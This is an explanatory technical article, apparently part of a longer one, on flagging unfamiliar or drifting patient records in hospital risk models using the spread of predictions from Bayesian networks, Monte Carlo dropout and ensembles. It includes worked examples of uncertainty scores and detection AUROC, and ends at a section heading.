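# Using Prediction Uncertainty from Stochastic Networks to Flag Unfamiliar or Drifting Patient Records

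## Unfamiliar patients, changing populations and the idea of the uncertainty flag

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate the chance of an outcome, such as death during the stay, from a patient's electronic record. Developers fit these models to past patients' records, so an estimate for a new patient depends on the assumption that the new record resembles the old ones. An uncertainty flag is a warning on the estimate that this assumption may be wrong. One way to produce the flag is to use a stochastic network, a neural network that makes many varying predictions for the same record. The software raises the flag if these predictions differ widely.

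Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, tested this on newborns, a group absent from their model's training data. They removed all 7,821 newborns from a set of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, trained a network to predict death among the remaining patients, and then ran it on the newborns. Age and weight would have identified the newborns immediately, so the researchers replaced both with the training patients' averages. Each altered record combined an average adult's age and weight with a newborn's blood pressure and blood chemistry.

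The network still returned a mortality risk. A network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and its last step converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so every record gets a risk and the network has no output for records outside its scope. The risk also gave no sign that a patient was unfamiliar. When Ruhe and colleagues used an ordinary network's confidence to separate newborns from familiar patients, it did no better than guessing. In their stochastic network, uncertainty was on average about 230% higher for newborns.

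### What a record looks like to a model

Developers have to condense a patient's chart into a fixed-length list of numbers before a network can use it. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. The charted observations include vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, which nurses verify about once an hour. The database also contains diagnosis and procedure codes, which hospitals record mainly for billing. All of these data arrive at irregular times and in different amounts for different patients.

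In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) summarised each patient's first 48 hours of intensive care using 14 variables, including temperature, blood glucose and the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness. For each variable, they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements over seven windows: the whole period and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. This gave 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features per patient. They put all features on a common scale and replaced missing values with the feature's mean.

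Filling gaps this way can hide an unusual patient. If nobody measured a patient's blood pH, the patient is given the average pH and looks completely typical on that feature. Only the number of measurements still shows that the value was missing. Gaps depend on the hospital as much as on the patient. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes records from 208 US hospitals, of which only 152 have any data on drug infusions.

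An ordinary patient can also have a bizarre record. Johnson and colleagues shifted the birth dates of patients over 89 to protect their privacy, so these patients appear in the database with ages above 300.

### Out-of-distribution records, covariate shift and concept drift

Each training record has a list of features x and an outcome y, say death in hospital. The records follow a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). The factor p(x) describes which patients arrive, and p(y | x) gives the probability of the outcome for a patient with given features; either can change.

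An out-of-distribution (OOD) record comes from a distribution q(x) that differs from the training distribution p(x). The newborns are one example. Ulmer and colleagues give another, a COVID-19 patient whose combination of symptoms was missing from the training data of any model built before the pandemic. Because the definition depends on where a record comes from, a patient from an excluded group may be OOD yet have vital signs and laboratory values that hundreds of training patients share, while a rare but genuine member of the training population may have very unusual values.

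Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x). Early in the pandemic, hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the patients left on the wards were sicker on average. Total alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, rose by 43%, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, define covariate shift more strictly, using the term only when p(y | x) stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues require only that the inputs change, which one can check without knowing any outcomes.

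Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the same inputs. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier and more aggressively than the one that supplied the training data. Fewer of its patients deteriorate from the same physiological state, so the model overestimates their risk.

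Real changes often mix the two. The same paper illustrates covariate shift with a specialist heart centre, whose patients have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. The model predicts higher risks there, without a matching rise in events. Strictly, that example also involves concept drift, because if events do not rise with the marker, a given level of it signals less danger at the heart centre than at the first hospital.

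*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that such changes can be gradual, abrupt or seasonal. Anyone using a model for years should expect them. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained an emergency-department model on 133,814 visits to a Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017. They tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years and found substantial drift between the training and test periods and within the test period.

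### One patient or a whole population

Flagging an unfamiliar patient and detecting a change in the population are separate tasks, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. A patient flag has to be based on a single record, before anyone knows the outcome, so that the clinician treats that patient's risk estimate with care. To detect a population change, whoever maintains the model can look at weeks of records together, and must then decide whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it or switch it off.

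Suppose the average age in an intensive-care unit rises from 65 to 68. This change can't be detected from any single record, since a 68-year-old is an ordinary patient. But if ages have a standard deviation of about 18 years, the average age of 1,000 patients varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 18/√1000, or about 0.6 years, so a three-year rise stands out clearly. However, one newborn among 1,000 adults barely changes any average, even though that record is the most important one to flag.

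Population change can be measured without an uncertainty estimate. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examined a risk algorithm used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It compared how common each input was in the first and last years of the study period, and treated a standardised difference of 0.1 or more as large. An uncertainty score should be judged against simple checks like this.

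In both tasks, prediction uncertainty cannot reveal pure concept drift, where the outcomes change for the same inputs. A network with fixed weights will still give the same predictions, with the same spread, for those inputs, so detecting this drift requires outcome data.

### Two patients with the same 50% risk

A stochastic network might return an average risk of 50% for each of two patients. The first belongs to a group with thousands of members in the training data, about half of whom died. Five sampled predictions for this patient might be 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%. The second patient is unlike anyone in the training data, and the five predictions might be 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

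The first patient's uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the outcome, and data from more patients of the same kind would not reduce it. The second patient's is largely epistemic. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, just as they would for the coin, but they can look the word up in a dictionary, while they can't know the result of the toss until the coin lands.

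They add that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of features. This matters in medicine because a new blood test might split the first patient's group into those who mostly survive and those who mostly die, which would remove part of what looked like chance.

The two cases call for different responses from a clinician, because the first 50% is a sound estimate of an outcome that could go either way, while the second is an average of guesses. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) explain that one cannot distinguish the cases from the average alone and has to keep the individual predictions. They trained 200 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The networks had nearly identical overall performance, but for some patients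 their predicted probabilities of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. A hospital that had deployed only one of these networks would have had no sign of this disagreement.

A wide spread of predictions does not prove that a record is out of distribution. Kompa and colleagues fitted 1,000 simple regression models to resampled versions of one heart-disease dataset and compared two patients from it, with average predicted risks of 55% and 65%. The standard deviation of the predictions was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would seek more information on the patient with the wider spread before making a decision, which seems sensible, but both patients came from the population that supplied the training data.

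### The hypothesis

The uncertainty flag depends on the hypothesis that sampled predictions agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where data are absent. Training fits every version of the network to the same observed outcomes, so the versions should predict similar risks for patients who resemble many in the training data. For patients unlike any in the training data, no observed outcomes constrain the predictions, so each version should extrapolate differently. If this is right, the spread of the predictions measures how unfamiliar a record is, and nobody has to list in advance the kinds of patient that might turn up.

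This is a hypothesis to be tested, and it can fail in two ways. The network's versions may agree on a patient unlike any in the data and raise no flag, or they may disagree about a familiar one. Kompa and colleagues write only that a record far from the training data "should" produce more uncertainty. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, agree that epistemic uncertainty is greatest where training data are sparse, but warn that the methods most common in medicine tend to underestimate it. How well the flag works may depend greatly on whether the varying predictions come from random weights, random dropout or several trained copies. The newborn result supports the hypothesis, but Ulmer and colleagues tested patient groups with subtler differences and mostly found evidence against it.

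### The two intensive-care databases

Most of the hospital tests use two public databases. MIMIC-III covers a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson and colleagues report 38,597 adult patients with 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012, plus 7,870 newborns. The adults' median age was 65.8, and the patient died in hospital in 11.5% of adult admissions. A larger successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 365,000 people, according to *M3* (2026), a paper on querying clinical data with language models.

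The eICU database is broader but covers a shorter period, 2014 and 2015. Pollard and colleagues drew it from a remote-monitoring service run by the equipment maker Philips, and it holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients. The Boston hospital does not take part in that service, so the two databases are independent. Researchers can train a network on one database and test it on the other as unfamiliar data. They can also leave a group of patients in either database out of training and introduce it later, as with the newborns.

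Two tests on MIMIC-III may use rather different patients. Ulmer and colleagues kept only adults who stayed at least 48 hours, which left 21,139 stays with a mortality of 13.2%. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained on 40,406 records with a mortality of 8.4%, and their 5,357 newborn records had a mortality of 1.1%. MIMIC-III also makes drift harder to study because Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, which hides the order in which patients arrived.

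### Detection AUROC

Researchers evaluate a flag by mixing OOD records with familiar ones and measuring how well the uncertainty score separates them. The usual measure is the detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD record gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

If two newborns have uncertainty scores of 0.09 and 0.04, and three adults have scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, there are six newborn–adult pairs. The first newborn scores higher than all three adults and the second scores higher than two of them, so the detection AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar records tend to get lower uncertainty than familiar ones, which is worse than having no flag because it gives false assurance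 about the unfamiliar patients. The AUROC doesn't set a threshold for raising a flag or account for how rare unfamiliar patients are.

Papers in this field also report an AUROC for the mortality prediction itself, which is the chance that a patient who died had received a higher risk than one who survived. A network can score well on this measure and still fail to detect unfamiliar patients. In Toure and Stephens's test, the ordinary network scored 0.922 on mortality but exactly 0.500 on detecting newborns. It made only one prediction per record, so it had no spread to measure and every pair was a tie. The stochastic networks scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on detecting newborns.

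## Choosing a network that gives varying predictions

Some of Toure and Stephens's stochastic networks detected newborns much better than others, so it matters how a network produces its varying predictions. Developers can make the network's weights random, switch parts of it off at random, or train several networks and compare them. Some developers confine the randomness to one layer to save computing. Every method produces a list of risks for one record, but the methods differ in how much computing they need and in what the spread of the risks reflects.

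### Bayesian neural networks

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training gives an ordinary network one value for each weight, although many other sets of weights would have fitted the past outcomes almost as well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) represents those alternatives by giving each weight a probability distribution.

The developer starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before seeing any data. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D:

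p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training patients' actual outcomes. If the network predicted risks of death of 10%, 20% and 90% for three patients, and only the third died, the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The posterior p(w | D) is higher for weights that fit the outcomes and were plausible before the data were seen. To get varying predictions for a new patient, the software would draw several sets of weights from the posterior and compute a risk with each.

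Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because its denominator, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, averages the likelihood over every possible set of weights. Ruhe and colleagues point out that this integral has no exact solution for a neural network. Brute force is impractical too. Their network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 128 units each. With the 588 features per patient that Ulmer and colleagues used, it would have about 92,000 weights, and trying just ten values for each would mean testing 10^92,000 combinations. Sampling methods can explore the posterior without knowing the denominator, but Blattmann and colleagues describe them as often intractable for deep networks.

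### Training a BNN by approximation

Variational inference replaces the posterior p(w | D) with a simpler distribution q(w). The developer chooses the general shape of q, and training adjusts its parameters to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the posterior, which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

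This formula still contains the unknown posterior. Replacing p(w | D) with the right-hand side of Bayes' rule and collecting terms gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D),

where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The last term is the intractable one, but it does not depend on q, so training can ignore it. The divergence from the posterior is smallest when the following quantity is largest:

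E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The variational objective is the fit to the data minus the divergence from the prior. It is also called the evidence lower bound because it equals log p(D) minus a divergence that cannot be negative.

Ruhe and colleagues maximised this objective with Bayes by Backprop. This method expresses each weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Each training step draws new values of ε, computes the objective on a batch of patients and adjusts μ and σ, much as ordinary training adjusts a weight.

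The usual form of q relies on the mean-field assumption that each weight varies independently of the others. Each weight then needs a mean and a standard deviation, so a BNN has twice as many trainable parameters as the equivalent ordinary network (*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, 2026).

Treating a network's weights as independent can remove the disagreement between predictions that a flag needs. Suppose that for all the training patients, the predicted risk depends only on the sum of two weights, which must be close to 1 to fit the data. The pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (1.5, −0.5) then fit equally well, and the true posterior includes both. If the two weights vary independently, their sum stays near 1 only if each varies very little, so most of these pairs disappear from the samples. For a new patient whose predicted risk depends on the difference between the weights,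 the missing pairs would have given very different risks, but the remaining ones nearly agree. Blattmann and colleagues cite earlier work showing that mean-field networks underestimate uncertainty in the gaps between well-separated groups of training data.

How much the predictions vary also depends on the balance between the two terms of the objective. For a single weight with a standard normal prior, the divergence penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, so a weight that makes no difference to the fit returns to the prior and stays fully random. If the data instead move a weight to μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8. The fit term grows with the number of patients while the penalty does not, so a BNN's weights become more certain as data accumulate.

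Developers can also multiply the penalty by a factor they choose. Blattmann and colleagues explain that if the prior term weighs too much, the network underfits. Its weights stay close to the prior, and its predictions are poor even for familiar patients. If the term weighs too little, the standard deviations shrink and the network becomes overconfident. In the extreme case, it becomes an ordinary network that gives one prediction per record.

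There is also no agreed prior. Dusenberry and colleagues tuned the prior's standard deviation and chose values between 0.15 and 0.29 for their BNNs. Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, used a standard deviation of 1. The prior's width affects how much predictions vary where data are scarce, but it has no obvious clinical meaning, so a doctor could hardly say which value is right.

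Each sampled prediction from a BNN takes one pass through the network with freshly drawn weights. Dusenberry and colleagues drew 200 predictions per patient. They point out that a hospital can change this number at any time without retraining, which is not true of an ensemble.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that no unit can rely too heavily on any other. The software normally turns dropout off before the network makes predictions, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on and runs the same record through the network many times, with a different random selection each time.

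Suppose a small network computes a patient's log-odds of death as −1.5 plus the contributions of three units, +1.2, +0.8 and −0.5. With every unit on, the total is 0, a risk of 50%. The risk falls to 23% without the first unit and 31% without the second, and rises to 62% without the third. Real software also scales up the remaining units, which this example omits. The prediction is the average risk over repeated passes with units randomly switched off, and the variance of those risks measures the uncertainty.

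The method needs no extra parameters and no change to training, so a hospital that already has a network trained with dropout can start using it at once. This probably explains much of its popularity. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies and found that it was the predominant method. However, 24 of those studies concerned medical images, so researchers have much less experience using it with patient records.

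*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the procedure a Bayesian interpretation. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout defines a distribution over weights in which each unit's outgoing weights take either their trained values or zero. The paper uses this distribution as q and shows that the standard dropout training loss has the form of a variational objective, with the prediction error as the fit term and the usual penalty on large weights approximating the divergence from the prior. The posterior that q approximates is that of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities directly to functions.

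This q is crude. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on running such networks on small devices, warns that it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and that the results are sensitive to the dropout rate and the network's design.

Each sampled prediction requires one pass through the network, though Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel. A modest number of passes seems to be enough. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of yes-or-no predictions, changing from 200 passes to 50 or 500 made no significant difference. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 passes on medical images.

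### Does the spread from dropout shrink with more data?

Ruhe and colleagues gave two reasons for avoiding MC dropout. The dropout rates need careful tuning, and the spread of the predictions does not narrow as data accumulate. Ian Osband raised the second objection in 2016.

In a proper posterior, more evidence means less uncertainty. If 5 of 10 similar patients died and every death rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the posterior for the group's death rate has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If 5,000 of 10,000 died, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that dropout lacks this property in a simple case. Training minimises the average error per record plus a fixed penalty. Copying every record a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so training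 arrives at the same weights and the predictions have the same spread.

They admit the example is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the penalty stays fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formulas divide it by the number of records. A developer who followed those formulas would get different weights after the copying, but the dropout rate would not change.

Gal, Hron and Kendall replied in *Concrete Dropout* (2017), where they thank Osband for discussions that led to the work. They agree that a fixed dropout rate is a problem, because training can then reduce the spread of predictions only by shrinking the weights, and weights near zero cannot fit the data. They therefore let training adjust the rate along with the weights. One term in the training objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, where the randomness is greatest, but the term for fitting the data increasingly outweighs it as the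 number of records grows.

They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell, and the dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Those rates seem high for such an easy problem. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that for linear regression the best rate reaches zero with unlimited data, so the distribution collapses to a single set of weights. The chapter reports mixed results for deeper networks. In one setting, a rate of 0.5 gave the best value of the objective, although the network predicted new data better with no dropout. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation as data accumulate, but add that there is no guarantee of how fast this happens.

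The reply therefore answers the objection in principle, but only for developers who let training adjust the rate, and many do not. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a study of outcomes in head and neck cancer, tried five rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best AUC. This selects the rate that gives the best outcome predictions, but the spread of predictions may be more informative at a different rate. Trying a separate rate for each layer soon becomes impractical, since five candidate rates in four layers give 625 combinations.

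A flag depends more on which patients have a large spread than on how large the spread is overall. Halving every patient's spread would not change their ranking or the detection AUROC. MC dropout may also get the ranking wrong. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on a curve with a gap in the middle of the data. Predictions from a BNN and a Gaussian process became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread from MC dropout stayed almost constant everywhere, whether the network had 15, 50 or 150 training points.

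Gal and Ghahramani had reported a more favourable result for MC dropout. They trained much larger networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far beyond the last measurement. The predictions made no sense, but MC dropout showed that they were uncertain. So the method can signal uncertainty outside the training data, at least with some networks. The BNN performed well in the newer test, but this does not show that mean-field BNNs would, because Djupskås and colleagues fitted theirs with a slow sampling method that does not assume independent weights.

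### Ensembles

An ensemble gets its varying predictions from several separately trained networks. In the simplest version, the networks share the same design and training records, but each starts training from different random weights. Because many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, the networks can end up with different solutions. Djupskås and colleagues found that combining dropout networks from several random starts made the spread of predictions grow in the gap, as it should, because the networks differed most where data were scarce.

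This procedure doesn't force the networks to differ, though. Blattmann and colleagues warn that flexible networks often converge on very similar solutions, so a large ensemble may contain few distinct ones. The procedure also has no explicit prior, which is why, as Popat and Ive mention, researchers disagree about whether to call ensembles Bayesian.

A bootstrapped ensemble adds variation in the data by training each network on its own sample of the records, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original set. Some patients appear in a sample several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. If only one past patient had a certain rare condition, more than a third of the networks will not have trained on that patient, and their disagreement with the others shows how heavily the prediction relies on that one record. However, each network learns from fewer distinct patients, which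 can reduce its accuracy.

Resampling cannot create uncertainty about things that are missing from all the data. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with software that learns by trial and error and has never received a reward. Every network in its ensemble may predict zero reward everywhere. A hospital equivalent would be a training set in which every patient under 40 survived. The patients under 40 in every resample would also be survivors, so the whole ensemble might agree on a tiny risk of death for a 25-year-old with a disease that none of the training patients had.

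Anchoring is a remedy for this. Before training, each network k receives its own random set of weights w̃ₖ, drawn from the prior, and training penalises it for moving away from them. In a regression problem, where the outcome y is a number, network k minimises

Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + (σ²/λ) · ‖w − w̃ₖ‖²

Here ỹᵢ is patient i's outcome with a little random noise added, σ² is the variance of the noise and λ is the variance of the prior. Where the data are informative, the first term dominates and the networks agree. Weights that the data barely constrain stay near their anchors, which differ between networks. The ordinary penalty on large weights instead pulls every network's weights towards zero, which makes the networks more alike. Osband and colleagues proved that in linear regression with normally distributed noise, each anchored model is an exact draw from the posterior.

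One type of ensemble adds a fixed, untrained random network to each member. Training adjusts only the member's other network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Away from the data, the fixed networks still differ, which keeps the members' predictions apart. This method worked better than anchored weights in reinforcement learning experiments, but those did not involve patients. The exact result for linear models does not extend to deep networks, so the benefit for patient records needs its own test.

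The usual argument against ensembles is that they require more computation. Ten networks take ten times as long to train as one, and each new record needs ten passes. The head and neck cancer study used ten networks for its ensemble and 50 passes for MC dropout, so the ensemble needed less computation at prediction time. Training time can rule out ensembles of large image networks, but it is often manageable for networks that read a few hundred features. Blattmann and colleagues trained 500 such networks. An ensemble of ten networks with 92,000 weights each has fewer than a million weights in total.

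### A Bayesian last layer

A cheaper kind of BNN has fixed weights everywhere except in the final layer. The fixed layers turn a record x into a short list of numbers h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, and the final layer computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of them. If the final weights vary independently with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the variance of the log-odds is

σ₁² h₁(x)² + σ₂² h₂(x)² + …

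If a patient has h = (2, 1) and the final weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the variance of the log-odds is 0.01 × 4 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.13, so the standard deviation is about 0.36. With an average log-odds of 0, one standard deviation either way covers risks from about 41% to 59%.

If only the final layer's weights are random, the software has to run the earlier layers only once per record. In a network with 128 units in its last hidden layer, each additional sample then takes 128 multiplications instead of about 92,000. Training is also simpler because the other weights don't need distributions.

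The saving has a serious drawback, because the spread depends on the record only through h. If the fixed layers give an unfamiliar patient the same h as a familiar one, both patients get the same spread. SNGP is a network designed to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. It also puts the uncertainty in its output layer, but it constrains the layers below to reduce this problem.

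Popat and Ive used the approach on clinical text, to detect dementia in 474 transcripts of people describing a picture and depression in 813 hospital discharge summaries. They made only the final layer random because an earlier study had found that this performed better than also randomising the layers that read the text. Dusenberry and colleagues had less success with the approach.

### Comparisons on health records

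The study by Dusenberry and colleagues is early but still useful because it compares several of these options on both intensive-care databases. The networks' inputs were a patient's medications, laboratory results and notes, grouped into daily blocks. The 200 networks whose predictions differed by up to 57.5 percentage points for some patients had nearly the same AUROC for mortality on MIMIC-III, with a mean of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003.

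That disagreement can change a decision. The researchers gave each network its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. Nearly all the networks agreed on whether to predict death for some patients, but they were sharply divided on others. If a hospital had used just one network, it would have made a clear decision for a patient in the second group, even though another equally accurate network would have reversed it.

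The researchers then trained BNNs with randomness in different places. The BNN that did best on MIMIC-III had random embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each medication, code or word. It had 7.22 million parameters, against 6.16 million for each network in the ensemble, or 1.23 billion for all 200. It was about as accurate as the ensemble. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more deaths with fewer false alarms, was 0.398 against 0.392, and its AUROC was 0.861 against 0.864. The network with a Bayesian last layer had the lowest precision–recall score of all the models on both databases, 0.370 on MIMIC-III and 0.194 on eICU.

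These results do not show which layer is the best place for randomness. The researchers tuned each network separately, and the fully random one ended up with 16 units instead of 1,024 in its recurrent layer, which reads the daily blocks in order. That network had the best precision–recall score on eICU but one of the lower scores on MIMIC-III.

There is less evidence about the spread itself. Dusenberry and colleagues compared the embedding network's predictions with the ensemble's for four patients and judged them qualitatively similar, but they did not test either model on a group missing from the training data. Encouragingly, rare words tended to have the most uncertain embeddings. "The" appeared 41,803 times in the training data and had the least uncertain embedding, while "colonial" appeared 198 times and had one of the most uncertain. The results for whole patients were less clear. Uncertainty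 rose steadily with age, as mortality did, even though the four adult age groups were equal in size. The spread therefore partly tracked patients' risk of death rather than how unfamiliar they were.

Blattmann and colleagues more recently compared a BNN, an ensemble of 500 networks and an SNGP on the records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer from a US screening trial. The models used 34 features to predict which men would die of the cancer within 13 years, and 536 did. The AUROCs were nearly identical (0.863 for the BNN, 0.857 for the ensemble and 0.863 for the SNGP), and the models' predicted risks matched the observed death rates equally well.

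The researchers then ranked the men by log-odds variance. A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher where predictions are worse, and for the SNGP it was. For the BNN and the ensemble, however, the men with the highest variance had the most accurate predictions. All the men came from the same trial, so this did not test whether the methods can find unfamiliar patients, but it is a reason to doubt a flag based on the variance of the BNN or the ensemble.

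*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on the body's electrical and other signals, is more favorable to ensembles. It recommends them as the standard method and describes them as well suited to finding out-of-distribution examples. It also advises anyone using a BNN to compare it with an ordinary network, whose probabilities are often a good guide to uncertainty. The disagreement about ensembles may be partly because signals and tables of patient features are different kinds of data. The results of Blattmann and colleagues are more direct evidence for patient records. They suggest that a developer cannot choose a method by its accuracy and has to test the spread of its predictions separately.

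The table compares the options for a developer who wants T sampled predictions per record.

| Network | What is random | Training cost | Prediction cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field BNN | Every weight | One network with twice the parameters | T passes | Ignores links between weights; sensitive to the strength of the prior term |
| MC dropout | Which units are switched off | One ordinary network, plus tuning of the dropout rate | T passes | Spread depends on the dropout rate and may not grow where data are missing |
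| Ensemble with random starts | Starting weights | T networks | T passes | Networks may converge on similar solutions |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Starting weights and choice of records | T networks | T passes | Resampling adds no doubt about what all the data lack |
| Anchored ensemble | Starting weights, anchors and noise in the outcomes | T networks | T passes | Needs a suitable prior; exact only for linear models |
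| Bayesian last layer | Final weights | One network with few extra parameters | One pass plus T small sums | Misses unfamiliar records that the fixed layers make look familiar |

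## From repeated predictions to a flag on one record

These networks all return a list of predicted risks for each patient, and clinicians won't read 200 predictions per record. The software has to condense the list into a single uncertainty score and flag the record when the score passes a threshold. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same patients differently. The threshold determines how many ordinary patients the software flags by mistake.

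Take three invented patients, each with five sampled predictions of the risk of death:

- Patient A: 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52%
- Patient B: 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90%
- Patient C: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%

Patients A and B show the same contrast as the earlier two patients with an average risk of 50%. All the predictions for patient C are low, but the highest is 20 times the lowest.

### Four scores for the same predictions

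Call the sampled predictions p₁ to p_T and their average m. Predictive variance is the average squared distance from m:

v = (1/T) · Σ (p_t − m)²

For patient A, the distances are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the variance is 0.0002. Patient B's variance is 0.10. Some papers instead use the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which ranks patients in the same order.

Predictive entropy measures how undecided the average prediction is:

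H(m) = −m · ln m − (1 − m) · ln(1 − m)

Entropy is zero when the average risk is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 50%. Since it depends only on the average, patients A and B both score 0.693. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The entropy is high because the digit is ambiguous, even if the network has trained on many such digits. A flag based on entropy would therefore pick out every patient with an average risk near 50%, including familiar ones.

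Mutual information removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = H(m) − (1/T) · Σ H(p_t)

Patient B's five predictions have entropies of 0.325, 0.500, 0.693, 0.500 and 0.325, which average 0.469. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction gives the mutual information, 0.693 − 0.469 = 0.224. Each of patient A's predictions is almost as uncertain as their average, so the mutual information is only about 0.0004. Smith and Gal explain that the score is called mutual information because it is the amount one would expect to learn about the network's weights from the patient's outcome. If different weights give the same risk, the outcome can't help to choose between them.

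Mutual information can also be calculated as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampled predictions from their mean, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sets out. For patient B, those divergences are 0.368, 0.193, 0, 0.193 and 0.368, which again average 0.224.

Log-odds variance is the variance of the predictions before the network converts them to probabilities. Each prediction has log-odds z_t = ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)), and the score is

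(1/T) · Σ (z_t − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the log-odds. Software should save the z_t values directly, because a probability that the computer has rounded to exactly 0 or 1 would have infinite log-odds.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 50% | 50% | 0.76% |
| Predictive variance | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.045 |
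| Mutual information | 0.0004 | 0.224 | 0.003 |
| Log-odds variance | 0.003 | 2.70 | 1.17 |

Patient B has the highest score in every row, tied with A on entropy. But a doctor with time to review only two of the three patients would review B and A if ranking by predictive variance, and B and C if ranking by mutual information or log-odds variance.

The appendix of Ulmer and colleagues' paper contains two mistakes in its account of these formulas. The printed formula for standard deviation leaves out the squaring, so positive and negative differences cancel and every patient scores zero. The published results can't have come from this formula, because a score of zero for everyone would give a detection AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every test. The appendix also describes entropy as low when the probabilities are evenly divided, but that is when entropy is highest.

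### Why patient C moves up and down the ranking

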